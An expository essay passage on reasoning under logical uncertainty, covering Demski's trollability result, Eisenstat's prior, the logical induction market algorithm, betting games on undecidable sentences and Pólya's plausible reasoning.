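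A reasoner who checks coherence only between pairs of sentences can miss a contradiction among three. Suppose the reasoner gives credence 1/2 to each of A, B and C, and is certain that exactly one of A and B is true, exactly one of B and C, and exactly one of A and C. The credences for each pair are coherent, but the three constraints can't all hold, because the first two imply that A and C are both true or both false. Checking pairs can take far less computation than checking every combination, though, since a thousand sentences form only 499,500 pairs, while their truth table can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

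Christiano also uses his framework to treat a mathematical theory as hidden structure that constrains what we can observe, so physical observations can be evidence about mathematical facts. People reason this way whenever they trust the number a calculator displays.

### A refuter with a time limit

Truth tables treat "everything has F" as a single letter and ignore what "everything" means. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang 2020) instead uses the *constituents* devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A constituent of rank r describes a possible kind of world by listing the ways r individuals can be related in it.

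With a single property F, there are four constituents of rank 1:

- Some things have F and some lack it.
- There are things with F and none without.
- There are things without F and none with.
- There is nothing at all.

They exclude one another, like the rows of a truth table. Every sentence with one layer of quantifiers is equivalent to a disjunction of some of them. For example, "Everything has F" is equivalent to the disjunction of the second and the fourth.

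*On Learning to Prove* (2019) had already represented beliefs by assigning probabilities to these possibilities. Some constituents are contradictory, but a limited reasoner does not know which, so it gives them all some weight at first. It then runs a refuter, a program that looks for contradictions within a time limit, removes the constituents the program refutes, and rescales the weights of the rest. Standard logic assumes that at least one thing exists, so the refuter quickly rules out the fourth constituent. If the four began with equal weights, the credence in "everything has F" falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

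Most cases are harder, and no program can decide in general which constituents are contradictory. But one can expand any constituent into more detailed ones of higher rank, and Hintikka proved that if a constituent is contradictory, then at some rank a simple check can detect a conflict in every expansion. So a refuter given ever more time eventually removes every contradictory constituent, and the reasoner has usable credences in the meantime.

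The difficulty is that the number of constituents grows very quickly with rank. With the single property F, Huang's counting formula gives 4 constituents at rank 1, 256 at rank 2 and 2⁵¹² (a 155-digit number) at rank 3. Arithmetic also needs relations such as addition, which make the number grow even faster.

### Betting with incoherent credences

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, doubt that weakening the logic is the right approach, because a real person's reasoning need not match any fixed set of weakened rules. Garber's reasoner, for instance, must still recognize every tautology, even one with 100 letters. Hacking avoids this objection by letting the reasoner determine what is possible, but then it is unclear how, if at all, coherent credences differ from incoherent ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues also object that none of these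 proposals includes a decision theory, so a reasoner with relaxed credences is not told how to act on them. The absurd bet on the parity of a digit of π, which looked worth 500 million dollars, suggests that this omission matters.

They illustrate the underlying problem with a statistician who wants the probability that a random point in a circle lies in the inscribed square. She knows that her probability is 2/π, but if she knows π only as far as 3.14159, she can work out its value only as far as 0.6366, and the next digit could be 1 or 2. So she cannot tell whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the point lands in the square.

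For such cases, Good had suggested imagining an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who withholds information. In the example, the Stooge draws random points and reports whether each one falls in a certain region, without revealing that the region is the inscribed square. The statistician treats the region's share of the circle as an unknown quantity, starts with every value equally likely, and applies Bayes' rule. After 10¹⁶ points, she is more than 99.9% sure that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the share is 2/π, so he can report that the statistician is at least 99.9% sure that the sixth decimal of π is a 2. Her credences are coherent throughout, but only because she does not know what she is estimating. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that she has no general way to tell the Stooge which question to substitute for hers.

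Their own remedy is to accept incoherence and measure it. The *rate of incoherence* is the amount an opponent can win for certain, divided by a measure of how much is at stake. For a single credence in a sentence that logic settles, with the stake as the divisor, the rate is the distance between the credence and the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A credence of 0.1 has a rate of 0.9 if the sentence is true and 0.1 if it is false.

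An incoherent reasoner can then ask which new bets would leave her no worse off. Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, and she gives them credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to only 0.9. Someone offers her a bet that wins if the third is true, loses if the first is true, and is void if the second is true. The usual formula for conditional probability gives a price of 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.57. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this price does not increase her rate of guaranteed loss, so it makes sense for her to price the bet as a Bayesian would, even though her credences are incoherent.

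They prove a similar result about learning. Suppose someone has incoherent credences about an unknown quantity, but her probabilities for the data given each value are coherent and differ between values. Under some technical conditions, as she gathers independent observations, Bayes' rule almost surely leads her to the true value and her incoherence shrinks to 0. In the circle example, she no longer needs the Stooge, because she can know that the region is the inscribed square and still learn 2/π by sampling.

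They conclude that personal probability can still guide someone who is uncertain about mathematics, provided we treat incoherence as a matter of degree. Their argument is convincing for random sampling, because the reasoner knows how likely each outcome is for each value of the unknown quantity. (She still cannot calculate her own rate of incoherence about a digit of π without knowing the digit.) But proofs do not arrive as independent random samples, and a mathematician rarely knows how likely a particular proof was to turn up.

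### Misleading a reasoner with true proofs

If A and B are independent and each has credence 1/2, each of the four rows of their truth table has weight 1/4. A proof of "A implies B" removes the row in which A is true and B is false. A is true in one of the three remaining rows, so its credence falls to 1/3.

Repeating this with a new sentence that has credence 1/2 and is independent of the others lowers the credence in A to 1/5, and a third such proof lowers it to 1/9. The odds on A halve with each proof, from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and 1:8, so after ten proofs the credence in A is 1/1025.

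Sometimes a fall of this kind is reasonable. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski gives the example of the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may well become less confident of the axiom.

But if B is a theorem, then "A implies B" is a theorem too, whatever A is about. Someone who knows this can announce "A implies B" without announcing B. In the example above, announcing B as well would bring the credence in A back to 1/2, just as learning T made the proof that G implies T irrelevant. The reasoner goes wrong because she hears only the weaker statement, "A implies B".

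The trick also works in the other direction. If C is refutable, "C implies A" is a theorem. When C has credence 1/2 and is independent of A, learning "C implies A" removes the row in which C is true and A is false, which doubles the odds on A.

Demski calls a reasoner *trollable* if someone can push its credences around like this by choosing which true statements to reveal. The most general of his results, whose proof he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any reasoner that meets three conditions: a program can compute its credences, they obey truth-table logic, and no theorem gets a credence of 0. For any sentence A with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, there is a series of theorems that drives the credence as close to 0 as one likes, and another that drives it as close to 1. The downward half goes like this:

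1. There is a theorem t such that P(t given A) is at most 1/2. Suppose there were none. Then P(t given A) would be above 1/2 for every theorem. It would be below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by comparing each credence with 1/2. No program can do this, by the same self-referential argument that rules out a program for a completion of PA.
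2. Announce "A implies t", which is a theorem because t is.
3. This removes the cases where A is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the weight on A. The cases where A is false keep all their weight. So the odds on A fall by at least half.
4. The updated credences still meet the three conditions, so the procedure can start again.

(If the program only approximates the credences, the bound in step 1 becomes 0.51, or any other number above 1/2, and the rest goes through as before.)

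If PA neither proves nor refutes A, someone can alternate between the two kinds of proof forever, and the reasoner's credence in A will never settle. If A has a proof or a refutation, the swings stop when the reasoner finds it. Until then, the person presenting the proofs can push the credence as far from the truth as they like without telling the reasoner anything false.

Demski came to the problem through a theory of updating in which a reasoner conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. He wanted the reasoner to respond to each proof as it would have endorsed beforehand, so he required its credences to respect a logic of provability called GLS. The trick still works under slightly narrower conditions. In a later post, *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he calls the choice of GLS as a model of limited rationality "highly questionable". Dropping GLS doesn't help here, because Garrabrant's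 argument never uses it.

One reader of Demski's post suggested that the damage would be limited if a proof of "not A implies t" always followed the proof of "A implies t". Together the two are equivalent to t, so the reasoner would learn the stronger statement. But this depends on whoever supplies the proofs always providing the second one.

Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner should allow for the source of its information. If you know that a person is picking only the red balls from a pit, you learn little about the mixture of colours from the ones they show you. Similarly, a reasoner who expected a run of proofs that counted against A might discount them in advance. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski replied by sketching an argument that such a reasoner is fairly easy to mislead, which rules out some of the ways round the problem. For example, an opponent doesn't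 need to halve the odds with each proof, because 69 proofs that each lower them by only 1% will halve them.

Demski is most concerned that a reasoner might do this to itself. A mathematician who hopes to refute A will derive consequences of A, so she will mostly find theorems of the form "A implies B". If she conditions on each of them and on nothing else, she may come to disbelieve A even if it is true. He asks whether any principles for choosing which proofs to look at next would prevent this.

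### Conditioning on the announcement

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that resists this kind of manipulation. Demski explained it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and then in a hand-drawn version, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). Like Demski's random theories, the prior draws sentences from a distribution, μ, but it rejects a sentence only if truth-table logic shows that it contradicts the earlier ones. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the draws as a series of announcements by nature. When someone proves S and it is the n-th sentence to arrive, the reasoner conditions on "the n-th announcement was S" rather than on S alone.

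Ordinary conditioning on "A implies B" favours the worlds where A is false, because the implication is sure to be true in those worlds. In Eisenstat's model, the chance that nature announces "A implies B" next depends only on μ and the announcements so far. That chance is the same whether A or "not A" comes up later, so hearing the implication is not in itself evidence against A. The implication only restricts what can happen afterwards. If nature then announces "not B", A is settled as false.

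Suppose μ gives 1/4 to A and 1/4 to "not A", and spreads almost all of the remaining half evenly over B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on and their negations. The credence in A starts at about 1/2. Someone then announces that A implies B₁, that A implies B₂, and so on for any number of Bs. A is still true if nature draws it before drawing "not A" or the negation of any of the Bs. A has weight 1/4 and the sentences that would rule it out have a combined weight of about 1/2, so the credence in A can never fall much below 1/3. With ordinary conditioning, ten implications reduced it to 1/1025.

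A weaker guarantee holds for every sentence and every order of proofs. As long as the announcements do not settle S, nature draws S next with probability at least μ(S) and "not S" with probability at least μ(not S). The credence in S therefore lies between μ(S) and 1 − μ(not S).

The credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Take such a sentence S and a finite set of other undecided sentences, large enough that nature will very probably draw S or "not S" before any undecided sentence outside the set. Only finitely many logical relations hold within the set, so the announcements eventually stop revealing new ones. After that, a theorem that connects S with a sentence outside the set hardly changes the credence in S, because nature will probably draw S or "not S" before it draws that sentence.

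The limit of the credences depends on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If these include every theorem of PA, the limit is a probability distribution over completions of PA. A program can compute the credences at each finite stage to any accuracy, although no coherent prior accepting PA is computable. These results are consistent because the credences obey only truth-table logic at finite stages and become fully coherent only in the limit.

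The bound does little to limit swings in credence for most sentences. As one reader of the illustrated version points out, the values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a μ above any given level. Fewer than 100 can have a μ above 0.01. For all the others, the bound alone does not prevent the credence from swinging between 0.01 and 0.99. The swings eventually die down because the credences converge, but nobody can say when.

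The reasoner also never learns that someone is selecting its proofs. However one-sided the announcements have been, it still expects the next one to come from μ. A participant in the discussion compares it to a person who watches someone pick blue blocks again and again but still doesn't expect the next one to be blue. The reasoner also expects nature to settle every sentence eventually, even though PA's theorems leave some sentences undecided.

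The prior also requires a consistency check for every draw, which can take exponential time, so it is computable but not cheap.

It also makes little use of patterns. An announcement changes later credences only by ruling out draws that would contradict it. If 7 appeared twice as often as the other digits among the announced digits of π, this would hardly raise the credence that some further digit is a 7. Demski still described logical induction as the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty, even though its credences do not come from a Bayesian prior.

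## Logical induction: credences set by a market of betting programs

Eisenstat's prior hardly learns from patterns. Two proposals from 2015 and 2016 required such learning, but each covered only one kind of pattern.

The Benford test, which Scott Garrrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and others proposed in 2015, checks whether a method's credences match a frequency. It uses a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast: 3³ (27), 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion), a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, and so on. Nobody can compute the first digit of the later ones. Benford's law says that in many kinds of data the first digit is a 1 about 30.1% of the time (log₁₀ 2), and there is no known reason for these numbers to be an exception. A method passes the test if its credence in "the n-th number starts with a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. *Logical Induction* cites this work as one attempt to state formally that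 credences should match the rate at which similar claims are true. But a method could pass the test and still give a credence of 0.9 to each of two sentences that cannot both be true.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with logical relations instead. They object that coherence in the limit lets a program hold any credence it likes in a theorem until it finds the proof. So they consider lists of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out quickly, even if the proofs are very long. "Quickly" means that the time needed to reach the n-th sentence is at most polynomial in n, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Write Pₙ(φ) for the credence in φ at stage n. A method is *inductively coherent* if it meets three conditions for all such lists:

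- Its credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges.
- If PA proves, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

If every φₙ is a theorem, then the third condition, with a contradiction in place of both ψₙ and χₙ, implies that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, even if the proof of φₙ is far too long for anyone to find by stage n. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that these conditions imply coherence in the limit, and they modify Demski's random theories to meet them. But the conditions do not involve frequencies. For example, the third condition only requires the credences in the ten possible values of a digit to add up to 1, so it allows a credence of 0.91 in a 7 and 0.01 in each of the other nine.

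### The rules of the market

Later in 2016, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, together with Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, found a single condition that covers both kinds of pattern. *Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its own prices. Roughly, the condition is that no efficient betting program can make unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. This relaxes the betting argument for coherence, in which the bookmaker may know any logical fact.

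The exact condition has four ingredients:

- A *deductive process* is a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, it has released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters by day n.
- A *market* is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day. Pₙ(φ) is now the price of φ on day n.
- A *trader* is a program that, on day n, takes a time polynomial in n to write down a strategy. The strategy is a formula that says how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including today's.
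- A *world* is a way of labelling every sentence true or false that obeys the truth-table rules for "and", "or" and "not". On day n, the possible worlds are those that make everything released so far true.

The last item is close to Hacking's proposal about which worlds count as possible.

A trader's cash and shares have a value on each day in each world possible on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

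For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the deductive process releases the sentence, the trader might lose everything it has spent. After that, each of its shares is worth a dollar in every possible world, and it gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA's consistency sentence costs 20 cents and its negation costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth $10 in every world, so a trader that could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market whether or not PA is consistent. Similarly, a trader can buy φ and sell "not not φ" whenever φ is cheaper, whatever φ means.

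Because of the limit on losses, a gambler who doubles the bet after each loss does not count as exploiting the market. Someone who bets this way on a series of unpredictable sentences will come out ahead after the next win, but a long enough losing streak can put them into debt by any amount.

Strategies also have to be continuous, which means that a tiny change in prices can change an order only slightly. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Buyers then make money if the price is below 50 cents, and sellers make money otherwise. A trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one share at 50 cents or more would trade at a profit at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling has to reduce its order gradually as the price rises, so at some price it neither buys nor sells. *Logical Induction* compares this restriction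 to seeing prices with limited precision.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm combines all the traders into a single firm, and then finds prices at which the firm makes almost nothing. It works as follows:

1. *List the traders.* No general procedure can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. So the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when its polynomial's time runs out. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every trader appears somewhere on the list, and the k-th starts trading on day k.
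2. *Limit their budgets.* The algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down the copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some possible world.
3. *Combine them with weights.* The firm's order is the sum of all these orders, with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ on the copy of the k-th trader that has a budget of b dollars. The most that this copy can cost the firm is b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all k and b.
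4. *Find the prices.* On day n, the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm's order for that day gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The firm's total gains can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so it does not exploit the market. It follows that no trader does, because a trader that exploited the market would have a copy with a budget large enough never to restrict it. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the others combined, so it would exploit the market too.

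We still have to show that step 4 always succeeds. The proof uses a rule for changing any list of prices for the sentences the firm wants to trade. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The rule is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm either does not trade a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world. The exact prices may not be fractions, but by continuity, fractions close enough to them keep the firm's gain below 2⁻ⁿ.

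A market with one sentence and two traders shows how prices combine their orders. At price p, let the first trader order 3(0.7 − p) shares and the second 1(0.2 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Their orders cancel when

3(0.7 − p) + (0.2 − p) = 2.3 − 4p = 0,

so p = 0.575. This is the average of 0.7 and 0.2, with three times as much weight on the first trader. At this price the first trader buys 0.375 shares from the second. If the sentence is true, it gains about 16 cents from the second trader, and if the sentence is false, it loses about 22 cents to it.

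This example leaves out most of what makes the problem hard. In the full market, an order for one sentence can depend on the prices of many others, so there is usually no simple equation to solve. The multipliers 3 and 1 are fixed here, but the algorithm scales down the orders of traders that are running out of money. If losses cut the first trader's order to a third, the price would fall to 0.45. Each trader in the example also bets using its own probability for the sentence, whereas many traders in the full market only look for prices that are inconsistent with each other, and a new trader joins every day.

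### Why prices settle and become coherent

Each theorem about logical inductors has a proof of the same form. If the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit the market, and no trader can.

Suppose the price of a sentence never settled, and kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share each time it was below 40 and sell it each time it was above 60. It would make at least 20 cents per round and never risk more than 40 cents. Since this would exploit the market, the price of every sentence must converge. (The actual proof has the trader buy and sell gradually, to keep its strategy continuous. It also has to limit the number of shares, because a trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would risk more money in each round.)

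This holds for any deductive process, whatever order it releases theorems in. So an opponent that runs as a program and chooses which proofs to reveal cannot keep a logical inductor's credences swinging forever, though Demski's opponent can do this to a reasoner that conditions on each theorem.

The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over completions of PA. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to release the theorem and then make 10 cents a day by buying a share every day. Suppose instead that PA proves that A and B exclude each other, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "A or B" settles at 60 cents. A trader could sell one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents and buy one share of "A or B" for 60 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where A and B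 are both true, the payout on the share the trader bought always equals what it owes on the two it sold, so it keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day. This works even if PA never proves or refutes either of the two sentences it sold.

If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of PA's consistency sentence approached 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total. PA never refutes the sentence (assuming PA is consistent), so there is always a possible world in which every share pays a dollar. The possible value of the trader's holdings therefore has no upper limit, and the trader exploits the market. This argument depends on the generous definition of exploitation, under which the trader never has to collect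 any money.

As a result, logical inductors do not satisfy the Gaifman condition. That condition would require the limiting price of PA's consistency sentence to be 1, but the price stays below 1. The same would hold for Goldbach's conjecture if it were true but unprovable in PA. *Logical Induction* describes this failure as unavoidable, because no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and satisfy the Gaifman condition.

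### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Demski's random theories are also coherent in the limit. The main attraction of logical induction is how it handles lists of sentences that are easy to write down but hard to prove.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program on input n proves φₙ, but this may take far longer than n days. Even so, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, so for large n the market prices φₙ near a dollar on day n.

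Suppose Pₙ(φₙ) kept falling below 90 cents. A trader could buy a share of φₙ on one of those days, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents, and then do the same with another underpriced sentence. It would hold only one share at a time, so its risk would be limited, but its total profit would grow without bound. *Logical Induction* compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas and came to trust the others before he could check them.

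The market also learns relations between lists of sentences. In the example, the sum of the day-n prices of "the program outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" on input n must approach 1 as n grows, even while nobody knows which output is correct. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3. Logical inductors therefore meet all the conditions for inductive coherence.

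The digits of π need a different argument, because the sentences are not all theorems. Suppose a list of positions in π grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit at the n-th position by day n, and let φₙ be the sentence that this digit is a 7. The list of sentences φₙ is *pseudorandom* with frequency 1/10 if one tenth of them are true, and if one tenth are also true in any infinite selection that a trader could make from the list. (The formal definition allows a trader to give sentences weights between 0 and 1 instead of selecting them.) If the list is pseudorandom, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1/10.

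To see why, suppose the price kept returning to 91 cents. A trader could sell a share each time this happened, while limiting the number of shares still awaiting a result. The definition covers this selection of sentences, so one tenth of them are true. The trader receives 91 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average, so it makes an average of 81 cents per share and exploits the market. If the price were too low, a trader could profit by buying instead.

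This gives a reason to prefer 1/10 to 0.91, which Good's axiom did not. But the result assumes that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, and nobody has proved that, or even that π is normal. If there is an efficient way to predict some of the digits, the market will come to use it instead. The theorem is also about the later members of an infinite list, so it does not specify what the price of "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7" should be on any particular day.

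Some unpredictable lists have no stable frequency of truths. *Logical Induction* gives an example with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which all the sentences in a group make the same claim about whether one remote digit is even. By the end of each group, that group makes up about 90% of the list so far. If one group is true and the next is false, the overall share of truths falls from at least 90% to about 10% or less. A credence of 1/2 in each sentence is still reasonable, although it would look badly calibrated on most days. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by considering only selections that put limited weight on the sentences that arrive while the trader is waiting for earlier results.

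### How long it takes

All of these guarantees are about what happens eventually, and the theorems put no limit on how long a mispricing can last. Suppose the proof of φₙ arrives on day 10ⁿ, and the trader in the argument above finds an underpriced sentence every time it looks. It buys φ₁ on day 1 and waits until day 10. It then buys φ₁₀ and waits until day 10¹⁰. After ten billion days it has made two trades, for a total profit of perhaps 20 cents. *Logical Induction* notes that the traders in its proofs are designed to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones would make money faster.

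For single theorems, no program can supply such a limit. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin and name a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once:

- One search looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program names for that margin, on which the price of φ is still at least that far below 1.

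If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. Otherwise, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

A logical inductor's credences on any particular day are almost arbitrary. *Logical Induction* proves that changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. One could set every price to 0 for the first billion days, and the market would still meet the criterion. So we cannot use the criterion to judge whether a credence of 0.3 in Goldbach's conjecture is reasonable today.

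The specific algorithm does narrow down the prices, but not in a helpful way. On any day, it gives a price of 0 to every sentence that the firm is not trading, so almost every sentence has the same price as its negation. The other prices depend on the arbitrary order in which the traders are listed. The copies of the 1,000th trader can lose at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹ dollars in total, about 10⁻³⁰¹. Even if that trader doubled its money with every bet, it would need 999 wins before it had a dollar to bet with. This is one reason why market prices do not immediately reflect a good heuristic argument.

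The computation is also infeasible in practice. The 50 sentences on a market can be labeled true or false in up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways, and the algorithm checks the firm's gains under every labeling for each list of prices it tries. Even if it tried only prices in whole cents, there would be about 10¹⁰⁰ lists. A stricter time limit on traders would make the algorithm faster, but the market would learn fewer patterns.

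*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and compares it with Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out but has inspired practical methods that combine the predictions of many experts. The paper lists 17 desirable properties of a reasoner and claims that the algorithm has 12 of them, though it was designed for only two: a program can compute its credences, and no efficient strategy can exploit them. The algorithm fails on the Gaifman condition, on efficiency and on deciding what to think about. The paper leaves the other two properties open: whether a logical inductor can reason sensibly about impossible suppositions, and whether it can count old evidence in favour of a new theory, as in Einstein's case.

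In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that their algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. A price may move because thousands of traders changed their orders, and none of them needs a reason that a mathematician would recognize. So even if the market's credence in a conjecture were sensible, we could not tell from it which arguments supported the conjecture or how much each one counted.

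I think the result is best read as a proof that a single computable method can learn frequencies, respect logical relations before it can prove them, and become coherent in the limit. Before 2016, it was unclear whether these demands were compatible. The result does not give us a credence to use.

These limits matter for an application to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI Safety*. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called *FairBot* cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of Martin Löb about what PA can prove about its own proofs implies that two FairBots cooperate. But a FairBot with limited time either finds the proof or does not. Levine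 proposes that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent could instead use the price that a logical inductor gives to "the opponent cooperates", and update it while the search for a proof continues.

This would give the program a graded answer, but it would lose FairBot's main protection. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true things about the programs. A program that cooperated at a credence of 0.9 could cooperate with a defector. A single game against a new opponent also involves only one sentence on one day, and the theorems guarantee least about such cases.

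### Betting on sentences that no computation can settle

In a logical inductor, only proofs from the chosen theory can rule out worlds. This is awkward for sentences whose truth no finite computation can reveal. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market that pays out on computations rather than proofs.

Some claims are easy to bet on even without a closing date. A share in "Bob will die" can pay a dollar when he dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay a dollar immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. The twin prime conjecture, which says that there is a pair of twin primes above every number, is harder to bet on this way because finding more pairs can't prove it and failing to find another can't refute it.

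Checking the sentence on larger and larger ranges of numbers does not help. The sentence "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" is false for the natural numbers, but true for the numbers from 0 to t, for every t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if the market includes sentences with four alternating layers of quantifiers, no computable payout rule can approach $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one. Two layers are enough, because such a rule would let a program eventually reach the right verdict on every sentence of the form "there is an x such that for all y, G(x, y)", which no program can do.

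Their solution, based on an idea of Hintikka's, is to turn each share into a game. If the sentence begins with "there is an x", the holder of the share chooses a finite set of values for x, and at least one of them must work. If it begins with "for every x", the opponent chooses the set, and all of the values must work. They continue until no quantifiers are left. A computation then checks whether the remaining statement is true, and the share pays a dollar if it is. For the twin prime conjecture, the opponent might choose 1,000, and the holder could answer with the pair 1,019 and 1,021.

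Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make two main objections to logical induction. One is that it ignores the structure of quantified sentences, so it does not relate "3 has F" to "some x has F". This seems overstated to me. PA proves that the first implies the second, so the limiting price of the second is at least as high. Logical induction does lack the Gaifman condition, which would tie the price of "some x has F" to the prices of longer and longer lists of instances.

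Their other, stronger objection is that a logical inductor assumes its theory and cannot explain why anyone should trust PA. In their market, a trader that believed PA's theorems would gain influence only by winning games.

They call a sentence *constructively true* if some program can win the game for its holder against every opposing program, and *constructively false* if some program can always win for the opponent. Their main theorem is that the price of a constructively true sentence approaches 1 and that of a constructively false one approaches 0. The proof uses the usual argument that if the price of a constructively true sentence stayed well below 1, a trader could keep buying it and winning.

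But the theorem cannot be right as stated. Take any sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y)", where F is a property we can check by calculation.

1. If the sentence is true, the holder can win by searching for a suitable y for each x the opponent names, which a program can do.
2. If it is false, some x has no suitable y, and a program that always names that x wins for the opponent.
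3. So every sentence of this form is constructively true or constructively false, and by the theorem its price would approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
4. A program can compute the prices. By watching them, it could eventually reach the right verdict on every sentence of this form, which is impossible for the same reason as before.

The proof has a gap because the rules let players pass for as long as they like. Suppose there is a largest pair of twin primes, and a trader bets against the conjecture and names a number above that pair. The other side must now produce a pair above that number, but none exists, so it never moves and the trader never gets paid. A deadline for each move would prevent stalling, but a player whose search took too long could lose a game it should win. The theorem would then cover only sentences whose winning strategies are fast enough to meet the deadlines.

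Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their theorem "somewhat weak" because it doesn't cover sentences that are neither constructively true nor constructively false. They also point out that traders in real markets will pay less for a side whose strategy takes much more computing than the other's. The price will then partly reflect this difference in computing, not just the chance that the sentence is true.

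## Arguments as evidence: deriving a statement from uncertain assumptions

The price of a conjecture in a logical inductor does not show which arguments moved it. Mathematicians can usually name the arguments that persuade them, and George Pólya catalogued the common types in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* quotes the one he called fundamental: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible.

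One of Pólya's examples, which *Is it plausible* (2023) discusses, is a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's. It says that every number of the form 8n + 3, from 11 upwards, is a square plus twice a prime. For instance, 11 = 1 + 2 × 5 and 19 = 9 + 2 × 5. If this is true, every positive whole number n is a sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on):

1. Write 8n + 3 = x² + 2p. Then x is odd, so x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. It follows that 2p leaves remainder 2, and p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
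2. Every prime of that kind is a sum of two squares, p = u² + v². So 2p = (u + v)² + (u − v)², and 8n + 3 is a sum of three odd squares.
3. Every odd square is 8t + 1 for some triangular number t. Subtracting 3 from both sides and dividing by 8 gives n as a sum of three triangular numbers.

Pierre de Fermat had claimed this consequence and Euler believed it, but nobody had published a proof. Carl Friedrich Gauss found one in 1796, and by Pólya's pattern this proof counts in favour of Euler's conjecture.

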